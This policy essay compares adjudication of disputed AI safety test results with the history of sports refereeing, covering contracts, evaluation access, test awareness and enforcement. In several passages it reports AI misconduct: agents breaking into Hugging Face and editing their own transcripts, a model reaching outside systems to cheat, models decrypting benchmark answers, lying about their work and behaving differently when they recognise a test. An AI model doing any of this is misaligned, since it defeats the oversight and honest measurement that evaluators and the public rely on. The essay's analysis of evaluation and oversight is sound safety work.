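A common test already exists in the weak sense that one outsider can run the same procedure on every developer's models. This was rarer two years ago. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that only 12 had been used to evaluate the most advanced models by March 2024. Developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of benchmarks. Kaiyom and colleagues therefore ran five benchmarks on 24 models.

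For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions in July and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break the safeguards on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held.

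A tester can partly avoid the argument about attempts by continuing until an attack succeeds and reporting the effort it took, instead of choosing a number of attempts in advance. In the invented case, if attempts are independent, an attacker would need 50 tries on average to get one harmful answer to a given request. The two companies might agree on that measure more easily than on whether to count one try or ten, though they could still argue about how skilled the attacker should be.

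FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that some developers already use. This answers the likely objection that the standard is impossible to meet, but nobody is obliged to adopt it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gray Swan's tracker aims partly to help developers set common safety standards, but the tracker doesn't oblige anybody to adopt them either.

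Governments have gone further on paper. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says AI has "no referee, no rulebook". Under the proposal, NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies would write a common hazard scale within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and assign safeguards to each level. The proposal puts this rulebook ahead of the referee because, it argues, examiners can't enforce requirements nobody has set. Its referee is a federal examiner inside each company, so "referee" here means a regulator, as it did for Musk.

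Three bills in the US Congress would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime, but none was law when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on them on 4 December. The White House had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so several auditors could be checking different companies before anyone has written a common test for them to use.

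A common standard will be hard to write. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a July meeting of nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety groups, where speakers repeatedly raised the need for reliable measurements and enforceable standards. Existing tests fell short because evaluators often ran models with a fraction of the computing power they get in real use, and because some models had surpassed the experts who graded them. A detailed standard could be out of date soon after the parties agreed on it, particularly if it named specific tests. A standard that specified only which choices testers must state and hold constant would last longer.

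### Football also began with rival codes

The AI industry can begin to use a referee before it has a single rulebook. Football had several sets of rules when it began to use referees.

Sheffield and London played under different laws in the 1860s and 1870s. The London association's offside rule required at least three opponents between a forward and the goal line when a teammate passed to him, while Sheffield's required only one. If there were two, a goal would count in Sheffield but not in London. Even a referee who had seen the play clearly could not rule on the goal without knowing which laws applied, and the adjudicator with figures of 2% and 18% has the same problem.

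The clubs dealt with this by choosing a code for each match. When a London side met Sheffield at Battersea Park in March 1866, they used London's laws, and London won. In December 1871 they met in Sheffield under Sheffield's laws, and Sheffield won. After that, they generally used the home side's code. The two results are only weak evidence that each city's laws suited its own players, because two matches are a small sample and home teams have other advantages.

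The London and Sheffield codes merged in 1877. The Football Association in London accepted a throw-in that could go in any direction, and Sheffield's association then gave up its own laws, including its easier offside rule. The Football Association added the referee to its laws four years later. But Sheffield had used referees in the Youdan Cup in 1867, and London had used one in the 1872 cup final, while both codes were still in force. Those referees needed only a single set of laws for each match.

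International matches went through the same stages. England and Scotland disagreed about the throw-in, among other things, and the home association's laws applied. In December 1882 the English, Scottish, Welsh and Irish associations met in Manchester and agreed on a uniform set of laws. In 1886 they formed the International Board, a permanent body in which all four had equal votes, so that no association could later change the common laws by itself.

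Two AI developers could adopt the home-and-away arrangement immediately. They would run the developer's own test on the model, then the rival's, and publish both results with the rules for each. In the invented case, readers would see 2% for one attempt and 18.3% for ten, which would settle most of the dispute.

### Rules for a single contest

Older sports had even fewer common rules. In July 1727 the Duke of Richmond and a Mr Brodrick signed articles of agreement for two cricket matches, one in Surrey and one in Sussex. No general laws of cricket survive from that time, if any were written down. The articles set the wickets 23 yards apart, the teams at twelve a side and the stake at twelve guineas. They also limited where each patron could find his players and allowed replacements for players who fell ill. Each side had an umpire, and any player other than the two patrons who gave his opinion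 on a point of the game was out of the match.

The contract's articles gave both sides the same rules, but left the final say to Richmond and Brodrick, who both had money on the result. The two men would decide "on their honours" any dispute about the articles or about anything the articles left unsettled, and any disagreement between the umpires.

Jack Broughton's boxing rules of 1743 applied to every fight on his stage in London, so the fighters didn't have to negotiate the basic terms each time. Among other things, a man on his knees counted as down, and nobody could hit a man who was down. The fighters chose two umpires as they came on to the stage, before either fighter knew who would want to complain, and a third man decided if the umpires disagreed.

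By 1838, when the prize-ring rules had umpires appeal to a referee, backers commonly signed separate articles for each fight. The articles covered particulars such as the date, the place and the stakes, which a third person often held, while the general rules covered the fighting. Combining general rules with separate articles would suit AI testing well, because only the model and the subject of the requests would need to change from one dispute to the next.

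This is a strong reply to the objection that AI lacks common rules, because the third premise only requires two companies to share rules for one test. They could agree on those rules by contract without the rest of the industry changing anything.

However, football clubs had a reason to agree on rules, because a club that rejected every code but its own had nobody to play. AI developers lack that reason, since each can test its own model, or a rival's, under whatever rules it likes and publish the score. Sport's method therefore works for a test that both companies want to run together, but helps much less when they have already published separate results. It could still settle the dispute if they agreed to run a new test, as clubs sometimes agreed to replay a match.

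Agreement was also easier to reach in football because many of its laws were conventions. The laws could let a throw-in go in any direction or require it to go straight across the pitch, and the game would be about as good either way. But the wording of a safety test affects whether its result reflects the real danger, so two developers who traded concessions until both were comfortable might end up with a test that is fair to both but measures the wrong thing.

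### What two developers would have to sign

The following clauses are an invented example of articles of agreement for one test. The maker is the company that built the model, and the rival is the company that disputes the maker's figure.

1. The test covers one version of the model, with its usual safeguards on. The maker changes neither until the test is over.
2. After the maker has frozen the model, each company writes 500 requests on the agreed subject. Each may reject up to 50 of the other's requests, and the company that wrote them must replace them.
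3. The testers send every request ten times, in a new conversation each time, with the same standing instructions.
4. An answer fails if it gives a person without specialist training practical help in causing the harm. A refusal, a harmless alternative or a general historical account passes. Forty marked examples, signed by both companies, form part of this clause.
5. Each company appoints one grader. Both graders mark every answer without seeing the other's marks.
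6. An adjudicator, named in this agreement, decides every answer on which the graders differ. She also reads 200 randomly chosen answers on which they agree.
7. The companies publish the share of all answers that failed and the share of requests that failed at least once. Neither company quotes one figure without the other.
8. The adjudicator does not decide whether the model is safe enough to release. If a dispute arises that these clauses do not cover, she records it and leaves it open.

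The third and seventh clauses would have prevented the hypothetical dispute, because the figures of 2% and 18.3% would have appeared together. A full contract would also need to specify which records the adjudicator may see and what happens if a company ignores her.

Clause 6 lets the adjudicator check answers on which both graders agree, a power the referee of 1881 did not have. If the graders had wrongly passed one in 50 of these answers, her sample of 200 would contain about four mistakes, and the chance of it containing none would be under 2%. If they had wrongly passed only one in 500, she would have about a 67% chance of seeing none. She would therefore detect general leniency but could easily miss a rare and very dangerous answer, so she would have to read many more answers on the most dangerous subjects.

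The fourth clause would be the hardest to write. People can count attempts, but "practical help" and "specialist training" need interpretation, and the graders of OpenAI's specification disagreed over similar language. The marked examples should help, since an answer is easier to compare with a similar answer than with a definition.

Much of the adjudicator's workload also depends on that clause. The test would produce 10,000 answers. If the graders differed on 3% of them, she would have 300 to read, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. If they differed on 29%, as they would with agreement of 71%, she would have 2,900, which would take almost 97 hours. To see which was more likely, the companies could first have both graders mark a few hundred answers from an older model, then rewrite the clause to address the graders' disagreements.

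The articles of 1727 referred every unforeseen dispute to the two patrons. Clause 8 instead leaves such disputes open, because the companies could deadlock if they had to settle them, and an adjudicator who settled them would be writing the rules as well as applying them. Leaving disputes open is frustrating, but the companies could add a clause before the next test.

Five developers make ten possible pairs, and each new model might need a new agreement. Negotiating each agreement separately would soon become tiresome, so developers would have a good reason to reuse the same text. Cricket also moved from separate agreements towards common rules. Its earliest surviving general laws date from 1744, seventeen years after Richmond and Brodrick signed their articles.

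## The adjudicator may not see the system that was tested

The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that the adjudicator can see what happened. A football referee in the 1880s might have been standing in the wrong place when a goal went in, but he and both umpires were at the same match. In AI testing, two companies can test different systems under the same product name. The first clause of the invented agreement therefore has the maker freeze one version of the model, because otherwise the adjudicator might examine something that neither company had tested.

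### One name, several systems

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and use some of them internally long before the public gets one. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

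In the invented dispute, the developer's 2% might come from a checkpoint it tested in May, and the rival's 18% from the version the developer sold in June. The adjudicator would need the May copy and proof that this copy produced the 2%. The developer might refuse to hand over the copy because an unreleased checkpoint could reveal how it trains its models, and because anyone who stole the file would have the whole model. The adjudicator could test it on the developer's computers, but then she would have to trust the developer to load the right copy. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer had given the fingerprint to a third party in May, the adjudicator could later check that she had the same model.

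Safeguards can also turn one model into two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) looked at the previous pair, released in September, in which Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The cyber safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

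An AI product sometimes passes a request to a different model from the one it is known for. In July, users complained that an earlier version of Fable had become less capable. Within a day, outside testers found that the model was unchanged but a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the September version ran on the fallback model. A rival could therefore report correctly that the Fable product had given a dangerous answer, and Anthropic could truthfully reply that the answer came from the fallback model.

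To establish which system was tested, an adjudicator would need the filter settings and a log of which model answered each request. Developers have a good reason to withhold both, since an attacker who knew exactly when a filter acts could write requests that avoid it. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a US government report, lists damage to trade secrets and to controls against misuse among the risks of giving outsiders access.

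Testers may also switch the safeguards off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so deliberately in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations developers publish before a release may not have represented how they actually used the model. A score from a test without safeguards isn't comparable with one from the finished product, so the adjudicator needs a record of which safeguards were running.

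The software around the model can cause similar trouble. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a cyber task that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A second tester with a working copy of the task might never have seen this behaviour, and could have accused the first of exaggerating.

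Even a developer's own table can mix results from different test setups. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a table of coding results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 contains only two scores that readers can compare with each other. An adjudicator would want each company's test harness, including its instructions and tool permissions, so that she could run both. But *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes the ability to measure performance as a company's edge over competitors. If that is right, a developer may guard its harness almost as closely as its model.

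Finally, a product can change after the first test and keep its name. If the adjudicator tests the public version in October and gets 4%, she can't tell whether the rival made a mistake in June or the developer has since fixed the problem. To find out, she would need a copy of the whole system as it was in June, including its filters and any fallback model, and a dated list of changes. A developer could object to the cost of keeping old systems running, and to preserving a version with a known weakness.

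A system's documentation can change too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is dated 9 June. Two days later, Anthropic noted in its list of corrections that the earlier text had described the initial version of some safeguards. It also corrected several charts in which "Mythos" should have been "Fable". Publishing the corrections was good practice, but an adjudicator who relied on the first edition could have attributed results to the wrong product.

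### Access and evidence

In September 2026 several developers promised outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, responds by asking how to make sure the results are useful. The distinction in its title matters for adjudication because being allowed to examine a system does not guarantee evidence that supports or undermines a particular claim.

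Batalis gives an example from biology. A researcher claims that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, and shows that treated cells contain less of it than untreated ones. The treated cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. The researcher had complete access to the cells, but her test couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model was released. METR could query the model for ten business days, with its step-by-step reasoning visible, and ran a small number of tests. But it based its assessment mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR disclosed all of this and called the assessment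 preliminary, which seems fair. An adjudicator would need more, because she can't check a party's scores by relying on them.

A vague claim is hard to test, however much access the adjudicator has. Cotra observes that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. If a developer says its model is "hard to misuse", an adjudicator could spend a year inside the company and still not know what would prove the claim wrong. If the developer says that the June version, with its safeguards on, gave harmful answers to 2% of 1,000 listed requests, she could check most of that in a week. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing evaluations to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, which would make access much more useful.

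The Brookings title is right, but access is no smaller a problem. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found that lawsuits involving AI often end in settlement or dismissal, even when the claimant's position has merit, because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. Courts can order a company to hand over documents. An adjudicator whom two companies appoint by contract would have only the powers they gave her, so she could easily get less evidence than a court would.

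How much access the adjudicator needs depends on the dispute. The rival can save every answer it gets from the public product, and she can read those answers without the developer's help. But she needs that help to find out which model produced them, or what an internal version did in May.

Some of the developers' reasons for refusing may have technical solutions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that developers want to protect their models and evaluators want to protect their test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. In principle, an adjudicator could use such an environment to run secret requests on a secret model and get proof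 of which files were loaded. That would make it much harder for developers to refuse a rerun on grounds of secrecy, though it wouldn't recover logs that nobody had kept.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a rerun on the right copy can mislead, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so those runs did not measure how well it searches the web.

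Anthropic's most recent figures come from its system card for Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026. An automated investigator reviewed transcripts from a behavioural audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

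cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint is fair. In principle, the 43% could consist mostly of trivial choices, or of cases where the model would have done something much worse if it had thought nobody was checking.

One small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The figures come from a single environment, and peralice tried only this line because it had seemed the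 most informative of the changes tested in an earlier post.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes Google DeepMind research in which Gemini acted unethically more often when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game. Earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced another model's covert misbehaviour. An adjudicator therefore can't adjust a result on the assumption that the test made the model look safer than it is.

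Suppose the model in the invented dispute gives harmful answers to 2% of requests when it recognises a test and to 18% when it doesn't. It recognised the developer's formal test every time but never recognised the rival's, which looked like ordinary use. If it recognises a share q of the adjudicator's requests, she should expect a failure rate of

0.02q + 0.18(1 − q).

If it recognises half of them, she gets about 10%. With 1,000 requests, her 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 8% to 12%, so she might well rule that both companies were wrong, although both had measured accurately. Sending 10,000 requests would give her a narrower interval around the same misleading figure. A football replay doesn't have this problem, because the defender can't change what he did after learning that the referee is reviewing it.

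The adjudicator could repeat peralice's experiment by running the test with and without a line saying that it is a test. If the results differed greatly, she would have reason not to trust the rerun. A small difference would be less informative, since the model might have recognised the test both times.

Seeing the model's reasoning would also help the adjudicator. Apollo Research (2026) calls reading a model's reasoning a primary way to detect test awareness, and lists Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that speculated in words about being tested. It also expects more capable models to be better at hiding test awareness. A developer might refuse to show the reasoning because a rival could use it to train an imitation, but that is a better reason to withhold it from the rival than from a neutral adjudicator.

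### Rereading the original answers

An adjudicator of AI tests can have a much better record of what happened than a Victorian referee had. After a disputed goal in the 1880s, there was nothing to consult except the memories of people who mostly wanted one side to win. An AI test can leave a complete transcript, so the adjudicator can read an answer as often as she likes and ask three other people to mark it without telling them which company made the model.

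Test awareness doesn't affect this kind of check. If the dispute is over whether a grader misread an answer, the answer's text is the same however the model would behave today. Reruns are still useful for other questions, such as whether a dangerous answer was a one-off or comes up one time in twenty.

A hurried reader can misjudge a transcript, though. When graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed the transcripts and suspected that the graders had bugs, because the model's account of its work seemed so honest. A closer look showed that the model had lied, and that its code used slightly different numbers from the ones it claimed. An adjudicator therefore needs the files a model produced as well as its description of them.

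Agents may also interfere with the record. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and modify their reasoning transcripts, according to Gioino. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Testers can reduce tampering by keeping logs where the model cannot edit them. Reviewing the logs reliably is harder, because long agent runs produce more text than people can easily read. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

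### What video review settled in football

Football eventually adopted video review, which gives the referee a record similar to a test transcript. For most of the game's history, the laws gave him little chance to correct himself. According to Nachspielzeiten, the rule that his decision is final dates from 1893. A 1997 addition let him change his mind if he realised he was wrong, or on an assistant's advice, but only before play restarted. The laws have included a protocol for video review since 2018.

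Under that protocol, a video assistant watches the match on screens and advises the referee, who still makes the final decision. The 2018 version covered goals, penalties, straight red cards and cases where the referee had punished the wrong player. The assistant was supposed to step in only for a clear and obvious error or a serious incident the referee had missed.

Video can clearly show that a foul took place a metre outside the penalty area, or that the referee sent off the wrong man. On points like these, the referee can usually accept the video assistant's word. Other questions require judgment, and supporters who have all seen the same replay still disagree about handball. When the question is whether a tackle was violent enough for a red card, for example, the protocol expects the referee to look at the pictures himself.

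Even the factual questions have a margin of error. If a camera takes 50 pictures a second, a forward running at nine metres a second moves 18 centimetres between pictures. An official judging offside must choose the picture in which the passer touched the ball, and choosing the next one could change the result. Newer tracking systems reduce this error, but a very close call still depends on the limits of the equipment.

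Complete transcripts would probably have a similar effect on AI disputes. They would quickly settle whether a model gave someone a working recipe, but the companies could still disagree about whether a historical account of segregation counts as a harmful answer. An adjudicator could follow football's standard and overturn only grades that were clearly wrong. That would save her time, but if a company's grader was slightly lenient on every borderline answer, she would leave all those errors in place.

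A football referee has to decide before play restarts, but the adjudicator would not need such a deadline because a safety result can be corrected for as long as the records exist. A developer that expects to lose the dispute has little reason to keep those records unless it has already agreed to.

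## What makes a ruling binding

The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that the ruling binds both sides. Good records don't oblige a company to accept what an adjudicator concludes from them. Football clubs obeyed the referee largely because a more powerful body backed him.

### Why clubs obeyed the referee

In 1881 the referee could send off a violent player, but only the association could ban that player from the next match. According to Nachspielzeiten, the laws in 1895 left punishment to the national association running the competition and required the referee to report offences to it immediately. By 1938 he had two days to report, and the association could suspend him if it learned of misconduct he had failed to report.

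These punishments worked because clubs wanted to play in the association's competitions. In 1884 the Football Association disqualified Preston North End from its cup for paying players. But northern clubs then threatened to form a rival association, and the next year the Football Association allowed professional players. It could discipline one club, but several strong clubs could make it change its rules by threatening to leave together.

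The referee's word became final in stages. The laws of 1891 had him decide all disputed points, and those of 1893 added that his decision was final. The lawmakers stressed in 1895 and again in 1896 that he had "full power", and in 1897 they specified that his decision was final as regards the match. Nachspielzeiten's list gives no reasons for these changes, but the repetition suggests that people were still disputing the referee's authority. From 1889, Huggins writes, rugby referees could send off any player who disputed a decision.

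AI developers don't have to belong to any comparable association, but some of them are discussing a body that might change this. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test models before release. The financial authority is a private organisation, but US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body with compulsory membership would have similar power. If membership were voluntary, the body would have to offer developers something they would miss, as the cup did for Preston, and it is hard to think what that would be.

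### Money in a third person's hands

Older sports could sometimes enforce a result without an association. In 1788 Leicester and Coventry played a cricket match for money under written articles of agreement. Huggins relates that the Leicester captain, whose side was losing badly, cursed his own umpire, who then left the field. His replacement on the second day reportedly had "less integrity". The Coventry umpire then gave a batsman out for playing the ball twice, and the match stopped while the teams sought a ruling from the Marylebone Cricket Club in London.

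The club ruled that the batsman was not out. Play resumed, but after a while Coventry refused to continue and left the ground. The stakeholder, a third person holding the money, looked at the articles and paid it to Leicester.

The Marylebone club was about a year old and had no power over either team, so its ruling couldn't keep Coventry on the field. Coventry still lost its stake, because it had handed the money over before the match. The outcome was hardly fair, since Leicester's captain had driven away his own umpire, but the stakeholder didn't have to judge anyone's conduct. He presumably needed to know only the articles' rule for a side that walked off.

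In Essex that same year, Coggeshall paid Maldon a "handsome sum" after losing a match. Coggeshall was winning the return match when Maldon refused to accept the umpire's decision, and it isn't clear whether Coggeshall got anything back. The losing side in such a dispute could go to court, but Huggins notes that this was expensive and uncertain, especially if the judge and jury knew little about the sport. A company that sued over a grader's error rate today might face similar expense and uncertainty.

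### What companies do with findings they can ignore

AI evaluators usually have no association or stakeholder to enforce their findings. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined what happens to such findings. They identified 1,120 findings about advanced models in 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

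Most of the findings didn't call for a response. The researchers classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public response to each of the 179. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86.0%).

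Governments and other policymakers also did little. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse results had a documented influence on policy, but only one of those involved binding action.

The missing responses don't prove that nobody fixed anything. A developer might patch a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or replace the whole model a few months later. It might also make the right change without crediting the evaluator, perhaps because its lawyers didn't want to admit that an outsider had found something dangerous. Some findings may have been wrong, leaving nothing to fix. Still, if companies had silently fixed half of the 154, that would leave 77 findings, or 43% of the 179, unfixed.

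A silent fix would also be a poor way to end a dispute between two companies. If the developer in the invented case lost, quietly improved its model and kept claiming that the old version had scored 2%, the public would be safer. But customers still could not trust the developer's next figure.

Nobody had asked the evaluators in the study to settle a dispute, so companies might respond differently to a ruling they had agreed in advance to accept. OpenAI describes third-party evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about its models, and a company is free to weigh evidence and reject it. Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and transport. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. An adjudicator would need the same procedures, because otherwise a developer could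 promise to comply and then do nothing.

### Whether the law can settle a contested result

Several governments have passed or proposed laws on advanced AI, but few of these laws give anyone the power to make a binding decision on a contested safety result.

The newest American arrangement can't make an auditor's ruling binding, because it is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They have also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that disagreed with them could presumably carry on as before.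 Such promises also tend to weaken. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review in July found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

The US government has shown that it can take an AI model off the market. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

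That power makes decisions binding, but it is a poor way to settle a disputed test. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much test results affect the administration's decisions, or how a developer would contest one.

Congress is considering more formal powers. Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models:

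| Bill | Who tests | Main power over release | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside each company | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval first | Sponsor announced its introduction on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | Summary published on 19 November |

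The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give developers due process, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act offers the clearest route for contesting a decision. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer under an emergency order could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington, and then to an appeals court. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day. If the order relied on a safety test, the two sides would probably argue over the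 test at these hearings, and a judge would end up as the referee. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version may differ.

The FRONTIER Act would also regulate the verification organisations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the July text, lists planned rules on conflicts of interest and on when an organisation would lose its licence. Horse racing did something similar in 1879, when the Jockey Club introduced revocable annual licences for officials.

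None of the bills is close to becoming law. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under this draft, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A dispute over whether a result is 2% or 18% would rarely meet that standard, even if the higher figure were right.

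All these proposals concern a decision between the government and one developer about releasing a model. The rival in the invented case could send its results to the regulator, but it would presumably have no right to a ruling on whose figure was correct.

The European Union already has stronger powers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is compulsory. Under that act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can call on the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. From August 2026, the act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. The Commission could therefore reject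 a developer's 2% and act on its own figure. But it would be enforcing the act, and a rival couldn't hire it to settle a dispute.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, so a court could have to decide whether a published safety result was misleading. But the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably protect a developer that had measured 2% with one attempt per request and said so.

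New York's RAISE Act is similar. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither state gives anyone the job of deciding between two companies' test results.

### What two companies could arrange themselves

Even without new legislation, two developers could agree by contract to send a dispute to arbitration, and courts would generally enforce the outcome. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 provides for this in the United States, and the New York Convention of 1958 does so for foreign awards in more than 160 countries. A court can refuse to enforce an award because of fraud or obvious bias, for example, but usually not because the arbitrator got the facts wrong.

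In the hypothetical case, an arbitrator might order the developer to publish the 18.3% figure for ten attempts beside its 2% figure for one. If the developer refused, the rival could ask a court to enforce the award, and the developer would be defying a judge if it still refused. This is the best support for the fifth premise, since any two companies can get a binding ruling if they both agree to one before the test.

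A deposit would work faster than a lawsuit. Each company could leave money with a bank, which would pay it out if the adjudicator certified that the company had defied her ruling. If C is the cost of obeying, D is the deposit and p is the chance that she detects defiance, a company that cares only about money will obey when

pD > C.

If publishing a corrected figure would lose the developer $5 million in sales, and the adjudicator would detect a breach 80% of the time, the deposit would have to exceed $6.25 million to deter a breach. A large developer could easily afford that. If the ruling instead delayed a model by a month at a cost of $500 million, the deposit would have to exceed $625 million. Courts in England and the United States may also refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. Deposits therefore look much more useful for making companies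 correct a figure than for making them hold back a model.

The stakeholder of 1788 paid the money to the other team. Doing the same here would be risky, because the rival would profit from provoking or exaggerating a breach. Paying the money into a fund for safety research would avoid this problem.

Insurers could put some pressure on developers to follow rulings. An insurer that covers a developer against claims for harm has its own money at stake, so it could raise the premium or refuse cover if the developer ignored a ruling. But the worst harms might cost far more than any policy would pay, and a rich developer could go without insurance.

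A large customer could reserve the right to cancel its contract if an adjudicator found that the developer had misreported a result. This threat would be most credible when another company sold a model of similar quality. Customers would care more about some rulings than others. A bank has a strong commercial interest in whether an AI agent can be tricked into leaking the bank's data, but much less in whether the same model would help a stranger make a nerve agent.

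Publicity costs little and needs nobody's permission, but in the Belfer study, published findings of significant risk led to a specific, credited public response in only 25 of 179 cases. A ruling from an adjudicator both companies had chosen might do better, because the loser couldn't easily dismiss her as unqualified or hostile.

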